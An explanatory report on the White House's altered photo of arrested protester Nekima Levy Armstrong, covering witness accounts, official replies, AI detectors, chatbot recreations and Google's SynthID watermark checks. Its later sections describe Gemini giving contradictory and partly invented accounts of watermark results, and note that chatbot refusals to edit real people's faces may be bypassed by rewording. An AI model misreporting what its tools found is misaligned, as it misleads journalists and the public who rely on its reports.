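The husband's video may not show the moment the photo was taken. Noem posted the photo 53 minutes after Bondi announced the arrest, so agents could have taken it after the video ended, perhaps in another building. No report matches the photo to a particular point in the footage. Levy Armstrong stayed calm while agents handcuffed her and walked her to the vehicle, but the video does not rule out that she broke down briefly off camera.

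Jordan Kushner, her lawyer, was also there. "She was completely calm and composed and rational," he told the Associated Press, whose fact check in The Journal quotes him. "There was no one crying." Kushner had an obvious interest in defending his client, and he mixed opinion into his account, calling the picture "outrageous defamation" and evidence of racism and fascism in the administration. A cautious reader would have had reason to wait for stronger evidence than his word alone.

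But Kushner also said on the day of the arrest that the husband's video "dismantles what they claim" and would come out soon. The Daily Herald reported that Marques Armstrong told supporters at the St. Paul courthouse the same day that his wife had stood tall and walked without crying, and that the family had videos to prove it. Levy Armstrong's side released the footage on Friday. If it had shown her sobbing, it would have contradicted both men within about a day of their statements.

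A rough way to weigh a witness's statement is to ask how much more likely the witness would be to make it if it were true:

weight = chance of the statement if she stayed calm ÷ chance of the statement if she cried

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defence lawyer would describe a calm client as calm 95 times in 100, and a client who had cried as calm 50 times in 100. The lawyer's statement would then multiply the odds that Levy Armstrong was calm by 95 ÷ 50, or 1.9. If the lawyer knew that a video was about to come out, the 50 might drop to 10, and the multiplier would rise to 9.5. The video then supported what Kushner had said. The two are not fully independent, since he may have watched the footage before he spoke and both came from Levy Armstrong's side, but together they are much stronger evidence than his word alone.

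In an audio message recorded during a call from jail, Levy Armstrong said the video exposed the administration's use of AI to manipulate images of her arrest. The footage shows her calm, which is good evidence that the tears were added, but it doesn't show what software was used to add them.

### What the White House answered

Kaelan Dorr, a White House deputy communications director, responded on X at 1:51 p.m. Eastern time, based on his post's ID number, just under three hours after the altered image appeared. He addressed people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes" and wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." AFP noted that he reshared the White House post with his message, so he was clearly referring to the altered image.

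Abigail Jackson, the deputy press secretary, mocked the people asking about the picture instead of answering them. Her post read, "uM, eXCuSe mE??? iS tHAt DiGiTAlLy AlTeReD?!?!?!?!?!" Internet users mix capital and lowercase letters like this to mock someone's words.

The press office sent Dorr's post to newsrooms including AFP, CBS News, The Minnesota Star Tribune and The Intercept (2026). Journalists described the same few sentences differently. Daniel Dale, a CNN fact-checker, wrote that the White House had "confirmed" posting a fake image. TheWrap (2026) repeated his conclusion, as did Mediaite's *The White House Confirms It Altered Photo of Arrested Protester*, which also quotes Dale saying that the White House had answered him with a link to Dorr's post. Marcus's article in The Independent, *White House appears to admit it altered image of Minnesota protester’s arrest*, was more careful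 and used "appeared to admit" for the same response.

One report, Tech Newsday's *White House confirms altered image of Minnesota protester shared as meme* (2026), describes a plainer admission, in which a senior White House official confirmed to NBC News that the image had been modified. This account is second-hand and neither names the official nor quotes the confirmation. The official also pointed to Dorr's post, so NBC's "confirmed" may rest on the same inference as Dale's.

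| Who asked | Reported question | Reported answer | Description of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale, CNN | Request for comment | Link to Dorr's post | "Confirmed" |
| NOTUS | Not reported | Email from a spokesperson about memes | "Admits", in the headline |
| NBC News, according to Tech Newsday | Not reported | Confirmation by a senior official, who also pointed to Dorr's post | "Confirmed" |
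| Marcus | Why the pictures differed, and whether the White House had used AI or other software | Dorr's post | "Appeared to admit" |
| AFP | Request for comment | Dorr's post | "Tacitly acknowledged" |
| Thompson | Whether the White House had altered the photo, and why | Email from Dorr quoting his post | "Did not deny" |
| CBS News | Whether the photo was altered | Link to Dorr's post | No verdict, only that Dorr called it a "meme" |

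### How far the reply amounts to an admission

Thompson's wording is the safest, because Dorr never wrote that anyone had changed Levy Armstrong's face. People also use "meme" for any picture with bold text over it, so Dorr could have meant the word "ARRESTED" rather than the tears.

The circumstances make that innocent reading hard to accept. Thompson had asked the press office directly by email whether it altered the photo, and Dorr replied by quoting his post. Someone who thought the accusation false would normally have said so. American courts use similar reasoning when they treat silence as agreement with a statement that a reasonable person would have denied.

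The White House was evidently willing to deny editing a picture when it could. In the email to NOTUS, the spokesperson wrote that the photos of detained immigrants President Trump had shown reporters that Monday "were not digitally altered". About Levy Armstrong's picture, the spokesperson wrote only that the White House account often posts memes.

These replies also help show which of the two faces came first, which the overlays did not settle. If Homeland Security had removed real tears from Noem's version, the White House could easily have defended its own picture as the true one. Nobody there is known to have done so. Together with the video and the witnesses, that makes it very hard to believe that the calm face was the edited one.

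The replies reveal much less about how the edit was made. Marcus asked specifically about AI and other software and was sent the same post as everyone else. None of the officials quoted by name identified a tool or the person who used it.

### The Community Note

X users also attached a corrective note to the White House post. Volunteers write and rate these notes, and X shows one to everyone only if people whose ratings usually differ agree that it is helpful. PetaPixel reported that the note described the picture as "digitally altered" and pointed out that the post had no disclaimer. TheWrap quoted the note as "Digitally altered image."

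*Birdwatch Note Rating* (2026) contains a longer text. It is a page on Birdwatch Archive, a site that collects ratings of Community Notes (formerly called Birdwatch). This note contrasts the calm face in Noem's post with the White House version and links to Thompson's fact check, from which its writer copied most of the text. According to Birdwatch Archive, one user had rated the note unhelpful by 2:42 p.m. Eastern time, and another rated it helpful at 5:14 p.m. These two votes do not establish whether X ever displayed this version. The shorter wording in TheWrap may have come from a different note.

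The archived note adds no evidence about the picture beyond Thompson's work. A displayed note did matter to viewers, because the White House post contained no warning that the picture was altered.

### Whether the image was a meme

"The White House account often posts memes to effectively communicate our message," the White House spokesperson told NOTUS. The account does often post memes. Trump or the White House had shared AI-made pictures of him dressed as the pope and standing beside a roaring lion, but few people would have mistaken either for a news photo.

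Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who runs an influencer marketing firm, gave a fuller defence. Huamani (2026) reported in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* that Henry thinks people who spend much of their time online will recognize the picture as a meme at once. Grandparents may not, but he expects them to ask their children or grandchildren about it because it looks real. In his view, angry reactions are welcome too, because they help the picture spread.

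Henry concedes the main point against him by assuming in his account that some viewers will think the picture is real. Those who don't ask anyone about it will go on thinking so. Experience online would not have helped much either, since a viewer who had not seen Noem's post had little evidence that the picture was altered.

Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics specialist who made one of the overlays, distinguished between images that can pass for a record of a real event and those that can't. He called a video Trump had posted, which showed him dumping feces on protesters from a fighter jet, "tasteless and disturbing" but not deceptive. The crying picture, he said, was "clearly manipulated, clearly not labeled". Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, similarly argued in the Daily Herald that the picture marked a new level of propaganda because the change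 was subtle and the result "looks completely plausible".

David Rand, who studies information at Cornell University, told Huamani that calling the picture a "meme" seemed like an attempt to pass it off as a joke, like the White House's earlier cartoons, and so protect officials from criticism for posting manipulated media. Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame told AFP that one could see such pictures as today's version of newspaper political cartoons, though he thought they lacked decorum when a government posts them. The comparison is imperfect because newspaper readers know that an artist drew the cartoon.

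An earlier White House picture is a useful comparison because it also added tears to a political opponent. In July 2025, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, criticized an immigration raid on farmworkers in Ventura County, California. He asked on X how many gang members get up at 3 a.m. to pick strawberries. The White House account replied with his official portrait, altered with AI so that he appeared to be crying.

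The post was clearly mocking him. TheWrap's *White House Mocks Congressman With AI-Altered Photo on Social Media* describes an invented quotation, "ThEy'Re JuSt StRaWberRy PiCkErs", written in the mixed capitals that Jackson later used against people asking about Levy Armstrong. According to Index on Censorship (2025), the caption called him "Cryin' Jimmy" and joked that the crop was "PRODUCT" rather than produce, implying that the strawberry fields were really marijuana farms.

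Common Dreams describes pictures of sobbing targets as a kind of house style for the White House account and cites an even earlier example. In March 2025, the account posted a picture imitating the films of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. It showed Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, whom immigration officers had arrested in Philadelphia, crying in handcuffs.

| Person shown crying | What the picture looked like | Signs that it was a joke or a cartoon | Disclosure of the edit |
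|---|---|---|---|
| Basora-Gonzalez, March 2025 | Animated film | The drawing style | Not reported |
| Gomez, July 2025 | Official portrait with tears | Nickname, invented quotation, mixed capitals | None |
| Levy Armstrong, January 2026 | News photograph of an arrest | None reported | None |

The earlier pictures give the White House's argument some support, because a regular follower of the account might have seen the tears on Levy Armstrong's face and remembered the Gomez post. But the Gomez post also had a nickname and a silly quotation, so even a stranger to the account would have noticed the ridicule. The Levy Armstrong post had neither. The White House used the caption to repeat the attorney general's warning about attacks on places of worship, and the text on the picture to accuse Levy Armstrong of organizing riots. A stranger would have taken that post as a report that an arrested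 woman had sobbed.

The objection about labels applied even to the Gomez picture. Drew Harwell, a Washington Post technology reporter, complained at the time that it had half a million views and no disclosure.

The "meme" defence also makes the White House's other pictures harder to trust. In the same email to NOTUS, the spokesperson asked reporters to accept that the detainee photos were genuine. If the account posts realistic memes without labels, the public cannot tell from a post whether a picture is real. Farid made this point about pictures of Venezuelan drug boats, asking why people should believe those or anything else the White House publishes.

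### The image in the court case

The post showed a woman the government was about to prosecute, and Dorr's reply grouped her with "perpetrators" on the day of her arrest. Kushner told CBS News that the White House was prejudicing potential jurors with a fictitious picture. According to Common Dreams, Anna Bower, a senior editor at the legal publication Lawfare, suggested that a fake, degrading image of a suspect could count as a "prejudicial extrajudicial statement", meaning a remark outside court that threatens the fairness of a trial.

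Kushner cited the picture in his four-page motion about Levy Armstrong's release conditions, which listed the false tears and darker face among the signs of the government's bad faith. The New Republic dates the motion to a Monday, evidently 2 February, while Raw Story dates it to the weekend.

He used the picture to suggest why the court had treated her co-defendants more leniently. He wrote that events in the week after Levy Armstrong's release might have shown the court that the government was acting in bad faith, and that if so, she deserved the same terms. His other examples of bad faith included the government's use of her mugshot as a "trophy" and Bondi's posting of names and mugshots of 16 other protesters. He also cited facts about her background, including her 23 years in Minnesota, her family there and her lack of a substantive criminal record.

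Lawyers must not knowingly make false statements to a court, so the motion is a little more credible than Kushner's remarks to reporters. It is still one side's argument, and it contains no new analysis of the picture.

Other defendants have since accused the government of bad faith on different grounds. In August, *Georgia Ellyse Fort’s Motion to Dismiss Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* (Walker, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) argued that prosecutors were punishing Fort for her journalism. It said that a Homeland Security agent had stated under oath, in at least 15 search warrant affidavits, that she chanted with the protesters, and that the government later admitted this was false. No known ruling in the case mentions the altered image.

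## What AI detectors and attempts to recreate the edit showed

The overlays and the arrest video show that somebody altered the picture, but not how. An editor could have added the tears with an AI tool or by hand in ordinary photo software. On the day of the post, AFP and the Washington Post's report in the Daily Herald left both possibilities open. Hany Farid told CBS News that the editor had probably used AI, although the exact method was unclear. Harrison Dupré asked the White House and the Department of Homeland Security whether generative AI was involved, and neither replied immediately.

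Journalists looked for more evidence by running the pictures through an AI detector and by asking AI tools to make the same edit.

### The New York Times' detector test

The New York Times checked the images with a detector from Resemble AI, a company that sells software for spotting deepfakes. According to the newspaper's article *White House Posts Photo Altered to Show Arrested Minnesota Protester Crying* (2026), the detector rated Noem's photo as real and found signs of manipulation on Levy Armstrong's face in the White House version.

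Testing both pictures made the result more convincing. Detectors sometimes flag genuine photographs because of unusual lighting, blur or compression, but most such problems would have affected both pictures, which show the same room in the same light and were both posted on X. The detector flagged only the White House version, in the area where the overlays had already shown a difference.

The result is weaker evidence that the editor used AI. "Signs of manipulation" could describe a face retouched by hand, and the Times published no score. Eight days after the White House post, Resemble AI released a free detection bot. The company's *We Built a Deepfake Detection Bot for X* (2026) says the bot's score covers content that is "AI-generated or manipulated", so both are measured on the same scale. It mentions the White House post as an example of manipulation but doesn't say how the image was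 made.

The detector rated Noem's photo as real even though somebody had pixelated the agent's face, so it does not flag every conventional edit. But its developers may have trained it to accept blurred faces, since news organizations often blur them.

### How a detector reaches its score

Developers train a detector by showing a neural network many pictures labeled real or fake. The network gives each picture a number between 0 and 1, and the training software adjusts the network slightly to move that number toward 1 for fakes and toward 0 for real pictures. After many rounds, the network responds to patterns that separate the two groups, including some too faint for people to see.

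The detectors tested in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) estimate the probability that a picture contains any AI-generated content. They receive no information about where an edit might be or how large it is.

The user or the company picks a threshold, and the detector flags any image that scores above it as edited. Suppose three real photos score 0.05, 0.20 and 0.55, and three edited ones score 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags one real photo and misses one edited photo. Raising the threshold to 0.8 avoids flagging any real photos but misses two of the edited ones. Lowering it to 0.3 catches every edited photo but still flags one real one. No threshold sorts all six correctly, because one real photo scores higher than one of the edited photos.

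The chance that a picture with a score of 0.97 is fake depends on how common fakes are among the pictures people check and how closely the picture resembles the detector's training images, so it is not necessarily 97%.

Some detectors also show where in an image they found signs of manipulation. In *Deepfake Detection Heatmap*, Ahmed (2026) writes that Resemble AI, the company he runs, adds a heatmap, a colored map of the regions that influenced the score most, and a separate score for the suspected area. The Times may have relied on a similar map when it located the manipulation on the face, although its article does not mention one. Ahmed warns that a heatmap is not proof, since a highlighted forehead may reflect compression or uneven lighting instead of editing.

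### Why compression and small edits cause errors

Many of the traces that detectors use are in a picture's finest detail, which JPEG compression rounds off. *DailyBench* (2026), a test collection of AI-made and AI-edited images, found that detectors generally became less accurate as compression grew stronger, especially when JPEG quality dropped from 90 to 50 out of 100. *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that resizing a picture once and saving it again as a JPEG lowered trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points. Pictures on social media have often gone through both steps.

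Training detectors on compressed pictures can reduce the problem. Pandolfini and colleagues used detectors trained partly on pictures that had been compressed several times. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real picture. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Their best detector scored 0.68 on uncompressed pictures and 0.66 at JPEG quality 60, so compression hardly affected it, though it was not very good even on uncompressed pictures.

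File formats can also distort tests of detectors. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined a widely used collection in which the real photos came from JPEG files and the fakes were PNGs, a format that discards no detail. One detection method appeared to improve when the researchers heavily compressed all the pictures, an implausible result because heavy compression damages a picture. The apparent improvement halved when they first saved all the pictures the same way. A detector trained on such a collection could partly learn to tell JPEGs from PNGs.

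Small edits are harder for detectors to find than large ones. Pandolfini and colleagues ran three detectors on about 337,000 edited pictures and 31,000 real ones. When the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, all three did little better than guessing. They did substantially better when it covered more than 20%, and at roughly 65% the best detector did about as well as it did on fully generated pictures. None of the three had been trained on partly edited pictures.

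A face can easily fall below the 5% mark. Suppose a head is 300 pixels tall and 220 wide, in a picture of 1,000 by 1,200 pixels. An oval of that size covers about 0.785 times the area of the rectangle around it:

0.785 × 300 × 220 ÷ (1,000 × 1,200) ≈ 4.3%

These dimensions are assumed, but they show that a general detector could struggle with an edit limited to Levy Armstrong's face. Resemble AI's detector may do better because, according to Ahmed, the company tunes its model to give more weight to the mouth, jaw and edges of the face, at least for face swaps. The Times' article gives no error rate for Resemble AI's detector.

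### NewsGuard's test of five detectors

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five other detectors in late April and early May 2026 (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). It started with 15 authentic images related to the Iran war and used AI to make two edited versions of each. For the light edit, it asked for better lighting and a blurred background. For the heavy edit, it asked for a change to the image's meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship.

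ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each edited five of the 15 images. The testers cropped the Gemini versions to remove the visible watermark. They then ran all 45 pictures through the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted a picture as judged AI-generated if it scored 50% or more.

| Detector | Real images flagged as AI | Light edits flagged as AI | Heavy edits flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
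| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | 9 of 15, or 73.33% (the two do not match) |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 |

Five tools each judged 15 authentic images and wrongly called them AI-generated in 10 of 75 verdicts, or 13.33% overall. The error rate varied by tool. ScamAI made six of the ten errors, while Hive and Sightengine made none.

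Blachez and colleagues made a mistake in reporting Hive's results for heavy edits. They write that Hive caught nine of the 15, or 60%, but give its detection rate as 73.33%, which would be 11. If nine is correct, the five tools together caught 55 of 75 heavy edits, which is also 73.33%, so they may have printed the average for all five tools instead of Hive's own rate. Either way, Hive and Sightengine missed more heavy edits than the other tools did.

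AI did change the lightly edited pictures, but only cosmetically, so it is debatable whether a detector should flag them. The percentages for those pictures are therefore not error rates. ScamAI's co-founder said his company's tool will flag a real photo if it detects an AI filter, whereas Sightengine's founder said its basic model is meant for fully generated or heavily edited pictures. Such differences help explain why at least one tool disagreed with the rest on 35 of the 45 pictures.

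A perfect score on only 15 real images is also less impressive than it looks, because a tool that wrongly flags 18% of real photos would still get all 15 right about one time in 20.

The audit is a good reason not to rely on one detector's verdict, but it is little help in judging the Times' result. NewsGuard did not test Resemble AI's detector or include any pictures that a person had altered by hand. The audit therefore cannot show whether a detector can tell an AI edit from a conventional one, which is the open question about the White House picture.

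### How generative editing works

In generative editing, the user gives an AI model a picture and an instruction in ordinary words, such as a request to make the person cry. Many of these tools are diffusion models, which produce pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, set out how a common type changes one part of a picture:

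1. The user or the software marks the area to change. This marking is called a mask.
2. A program called an encoder compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers. If it shrinks each side eightfold, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128, and each cell stands for 64 pixels.
3. The model fills the masked cells with new content by removing noise in stages, guided by the instruction. It keeps the other cells as they were.
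4. A decoder turns the whole grid back into pixels.

The last step also changes the picture outside the mask. The grid is too small to hold random fine grain, such as camera sensor noise, so the decoder redraws the background without some of that grain. In a test by Nebioglu and colleagues, encoding and decoding alone accounted for about 97% of the shift in the background's fine detail. Some software then pastes the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask as a fifth step.

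Other tools redraw the whole image. *TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024), a collection of AI-edited pictures, separates edits that splice a new region into the original from those that regenerate the entire image. Pandolfini and colleagues note that full regeneration is often the default in chat-based tools and can change a person's identity or the lighting when the user hasn't asked for it. *ManipShield* (2025) describes Nano Banana, Google's image editing model, as making fast global edits from simple written commands.

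This difference affects forensic tools that try to mark the edited area by finding the boundary between traces of editing and untouched surroundings. *TGIF2* (2026), a larger successor to the 2024 collection, found that some recent tools work reliably on spliced pictures but struggle on fully regenerated ones, which have no such boundary.

### What the unchanged background suggests

Thompson described the agent, room and blur as unchanged. At first sight, this suggests an edit limited to the face, either by hand or with a mask, because an AI tool that redraws the whole image often alters other parts too. *SR-Edit* (2026) warns that even a successful AI edit can shift textures and other small details outside the requested edit.

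*ConserveEdit* (2026) measured the effect on 1,053 test edits by the AI model Qwen-Image-Edit. Outside the area to be changed, the results matched the originals at only 12.1 decibels on a scale called PSNR, where higher means closer. That corresponds to a typical difference, on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, of about 63:

typical difference = 255 ÷ 10^(12.1 ÷ 20) ≈ 63

A typical difference of 63 is very large, given that 40 decibels corresponds to a difference of about 2.5, although slight misalignment may account for part of it. When the researchers pasted the new content into the original through a mask, the pixels outside the mask stayed identical.

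The Times' experiment weakens the inference from the background. Gemini and Grok both produced pictures nearly identical to the White House version, so at least some chat-based tools could keep the agent and the room looking the same. A background that looks unchanged is therefore consistent with all the methods in the table below.

| Possible method | How the background would look | How its pixels would probably differ from Noem's photo |
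|---|---|---|
| Retouching the face by hand | Same | Compression errors only |
| AI edit of the face, with the original background pasted back | Same | Compression errors only |
| AI edit of the face, without pasting back | Same | Compression errors and some loss of fine grain |
| AI redrawing the whole picture | Same or slightly altered | Larger differences, especially in texture and along edges |

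A pixel comparison could therefore distinguish some of these methods. A tester would resave Noem's photo at several sizes and quality settings and measure how much the curtain and the agent's clothing change. If the background of the White House image differs from Noem's by much more than that, somebody probably ran the whole picture through an AI model, since a person retouching a face has no reason to redraw a curtain. If the differences are no larger than resaving would cause, hand editing and masked AI editing both remain possible.

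A practical weakness of the test is that whoever added the "ARRESTED" text probably exported the finished graphic from design software, which may have resized or sharpened it. None of the newsrooms that compared the pictures reported making this measurement.

### The recreations

The New York Times made its nearly identical versions by asking Gemini and Grok, the chatbots from Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter Noem's photo. The technology site Gizmodo tried more tools, mainly to see which would refuse. Its article *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?* reports that Gemini and ChatGPT edited the photo to show Levy Armstrong crying, while Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused. Claude replied, "I can't edit images to add manipulated emotional expressions to photos of real people." Grok was down when Gizmodo tried it.

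| Tool | The New York Times | Gizmodo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Nearly identical image | Made the edit |
| Grok | Nearly identical image | Service down |
| ChatGPT | No result reported | Made the edit |
| Copilot | No result reported | Refused |
| Claude | No result reported | Refused |

These tests show that anyone with Noem's photo and a chatbot could have made the picture without any photo-editing skill. That is consistent with the half hour between the two posts.

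The recreations do not show which tool the White House used. Between them, the two newsrooms recreated the edit with products from three companies, and probably at most one of those products made the published picture. Other AI editors that neither newsroom tried could probably make the same edit. The refusals by Copilot and Claude do not rule them out with certainty, because a chatbot may refuse one request and accept another worded differently. Gizmodo concluded that the picture was most likely made with AI but that the generator was unclear.

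The recreations also do not prove that the editor used AI, since an AI tool can imitate an image made by other means. The testers started from Noem's photo, which already showed the agent, the room and Levy Armstrong's pose, so only the face had to match. Many crying faces have an open mouth, a furrowed brow and tears, so an AI tool and a human retoucher might independently make similar ones.

Details that nobody needed to change, such as the missing lipstick, would be more revealing. A researcher could ask an AI tool 100 times for a crying face, and ask retouchers who had never seen the White House picture to make the same edit by hand. If the lipstick disappeared in 60% of the AI versions and 20% of the handmade ones (both invented figures), its absence from the White House picture would triple the odds that AI made the edit. Neither newsroom reported how many attempts it made, what instructions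 it used or whether its versions kept the lipstick.

### AI or conventional editing

Farid thought AI was likely used. This does not contradict the Washington Post's statement that the method was unclear, since the Post was reporting what had been established that day. CBS News did not report Farid's reasons in detail, but he did say that the White House had shared AI-made or AI-manipulated content before. The account had used AI to add tears to Jimmy Gomez's portrait six months earlier, so the same method would be an obvious choice for Levy Armstrong.

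The extent of the changes to the face also suggests that AI was used. Painting a few tears by hand is easy, but opening a closed mouth, creasing the forehead and making the result look like a photograph takes skill and time. An AI tool can make all these changes from one instruction.

A skilled person could still have made the edit by hand within half an hour, perhaps by adapting the mouth from another photograph. AI tools and ordinary software also overlap. Adobe Photoshop, the best-known conventional photo editor, has an AI feature called Generative Fill that replaces a selected area with new content. Someone could have used it on the face, then adjusted the result and added the lettering by hand.

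AI is therefore the most likely explanation, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. A hidden watermark would be more direct evidence if the editor used a Google tool, but The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reported that Google's check gave contradictory results.

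## Why Google's watermark check gave three different answers

Google's AI tools hide a signal called SynthID in the pictures they make or edit. On 22 January, The Intercept used the Gemini chatbot to check the White House image for that signal. Gemini first reported that Google AI had been used on the picture, then that the picture was authentic, and finally that Google AI had not made it. No known report includes an explanation from Google. The most likely source of the inconsistency is the chatbot, which relayed the detector's results to the journalists, but an error in the detector is also possible.

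### How SynthID marks a picture

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built SynthID from two neural networks that it trained together, one to add the mark and one to find it. The laboratory's researchers Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, call the two networks the encoder and the decoder. (This encoder is not the one that compresses pictures inside a diffusion model.) They work as follows:

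1. An image model finishes a picture.
2. The encoder changes the pixels slightly, by too little for people to notice.
3. When somebody later checks a copy, the decoder gives it a score for how likely it is to carry the mark. The decoder needs only that copy, not the unmarked picture or the user's instruction.
4. Software compares the score with a threshold.

Because the encoder starts only after the image model has finished, Google can use the same mark for all its image models.

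Training adjusts both networks to make two kinds of error rarer, while limiting how much the mark shows:

errors = marked pictures missed + unmarked pictures flagged

visible change ≤ a fixed limit

Without the limit, training would favor a strong mark that is easy to find but also easy to see. The training pictures include altered copies, so the decoder learns to find the mark even after someone has cropped, recolored or compressed a picture.

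Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID for partner companies on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change. They set the threshold so that the decoder would wrongly flag about 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The decoder found the mark in 99.98% of marked pictures when the strength of each change varied at random, and in 99.72% at the harshest settings. The rate was lowest, at 98.06%, when several changes were combined at their harshest settings. Lettering and logos laid over the picture made no difference. If Gemini's version performs similarly, neither the word "ARRESTED" nor X's compression should normally have hidden a mark in the White House image.

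Some scores are too close to call, and Gowal and colleagues describe a way for the system to withhold a verdict. It compares the new score with the scores of example pictures whose status the developers know:

p(unmarked) = (1 + unmarked examples scoring as high or higher) ÷ (1 + all unmarked examples)

p(marked) = (1 + marked examples scoring as low or lower) ÷ (1 + all marked examples)

A very small value means the picture would be unusual in that group. In the invented cases below, each group has 999 examples and is ruled out when its value is below 0.01.

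| Invented picture | Unmarked examples scoring as high | Marked examples scoring as low | p(unmarked) | p(marked) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 400 | 0.003 | 0.401 | Marked |
| B | 300 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.002 | Not marked |
| C | 15 | 12 | 0.016 | 0.013 | None |

Picture C would be unusual in either group, but not unusual enough to rule one out.

### The Intercept's three tests

Google had opened the check to Gemini users two months earlier. Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, told users to upload a picture and ask whether Google AI had made it. Gemini would then look for the watermark and "use its own reasoning" to write a reply. The reply could therefore mix the detector's result with the chatbot's own guesses.

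For its first test, The Intercept uploaded three files together: the White House image as saved from X, a copy of it that the journalists had cropped and re-encoded to see whether the watermark would survive, and Noem's photo, which they had downloaded from the messaging app Signal.

Gemini replied that, according to SynthID, Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two pictures. It added that technical markers in both files indicated that Google's tools had been used "to alter the subject's appearance". It also said that Noem's version appeared to be the original photograph.

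Part of that reply cannot have come from the watermark. A SynthID mark shows that a Google tool processed a picture, but not that the tool changed a woman's face, and the absence of a mark doesn't show that a photo is the original. Gemini's claims about the changed face and the original photo were reasonable, but it may have based them on a comparison of the faces or on the wording of the question.

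The Intercept published a story saying the White House had used Google's AI. A few hours later, a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result of the watermark check and asked for the exact files. The journalists sent the files, and the spokesperson then asked them whether they could get the same result again.

In this second test, Gemini called the White House image "an authentic photograph". It did not mention SynthID, although the journalists had asked for it by name. It also described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic while a federal agent escorted her, which fits Noem's photo, not the White House image. Gemini may have mixed up the two pictures or invented the description. Either way, its answer is not evidence that the detector ran and found no watermark.

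Less than an hour later, the journalists tried a third time. Gemini replied that a SynthID analysis showed the image "was not made with Google AI", but that another company's AI could have made it. Only the first and third answers reported a SynthID result, so the contradiction is between those two.

### Google's response and the new headline

Katelin Jabbari, a corporate communications manager at Google, told The Intercept that the company was "trying to understand the discrepancy". She repeatedly asked whether the journalists could reproduce the first result, since nobody she knew of at Google had managed to. Google also wanted the exact wording of the first question. The journalists had not kept it, but they remembered simply asking for a check of whether SynthID detected Google's AI. They gave Google the files and details of their queries so it could search its logs. After further questions,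 Jabbari answered, "Sorry, don't have anything for you."

The first test is harder to repeat without the exact wording of the question, because a chatbot's answer can change when a user rephrases a question. But the wording would not normally affect whether a file contains a watermark. Google's logs might record whether Gemini called the detector and what result it returned, but Google has not published them.

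The Intercept corrected its story on 24 January. The first headline, which survives in a repost, began *White House Doctored Photo With Google AI*, and the new one dropped the word "Google". The Intercept also added that later tests had given inconsistent results. But it kept a line under the new headline saying that its analysis "indicated" the use of Google AI tools, which was too strong after the third test. The new headline still presented the use of AI as a fact. AI probably was used, given the detector test and the recreations by other newsrooms, but the Gemini check no longer supported that claim.

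### Detector error or chatbot error

The first answer could have been a false positive, meaning that the detector found a mark in a picture without one. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Full Fact called the pictures "apparently real" because its finding relied partly on those denials. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

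The first answer could instead have been right, and the third could have missed a real watermark. Google warns in its help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, that a very small edit may not carry a detectable watermark and that a watermark can become undetectable after many alterations. An edit to one face might be too small to carry a detectable one.

Neither kind of detector error easily explains why the answer changed, though. A decoder should give the same file the same score under the same settings, so it should repeat any error. Something would have had to change between the tests. Gemini might have resized the file differently, for example, and moved a borderline score across the threshold. Google might also have updated the decoder, which Gowal and colleagues say is far easier than changing the encoder, but no report mentions an update that afternoon.

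A simpler explanation for the change is that Gemini misreported the detector's results. It might have made up a result without running the detector, attached one picture's result to another, or reported an unclear result as a yes one time and a no another. The second test shows that something went wrong outside the detector, because Gemini's answer described a sobbing woman as stoic, and a watermark detector doesn't describe what a picture shows.

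Gemini made a similar mistake in October 2026. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes uploading an AI-made picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified the picture as AI-made or AI-edited, but added that the original photograph, without Grimace, dated from March 2024 at Trump's golf club in West Palm Beach. Novak could find no such photograph. A reader could not have told from the reply alone that the verdict was correct and the history invented.

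### The fault that Lead Stories found in July

In July 2026, Lead Stories found a specific way Gemini could give the wrong result. Lead Stories co-founder Schenk reports in *Warning* that Gemini detected a SynthID watermark in a video, but detected none in the same file in later chats. Further tests suggested that Gemini was repeating the first file's result for every later file in a chat.

To test this, Schenk had Gemini make a picture of a confused-looking robot and took a real photo of a confused-looking fact-checker. He also prepared a short video of each. He then opened four separate chats, uploaded one file in each and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark. After Gemini answered, he uploaded the file's real or AI-made counterpart in the same chat and asked again.

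| First file | Second file | Gemini's result for both | Mistake on the second file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photo | AI picture | No watermark | Missed a mark |
| AI picture | Real photo | Watermark | Found a mark that was not there |
| AI video | Real video | Watermark | Found a mark that was not there |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark | Missed a mark |

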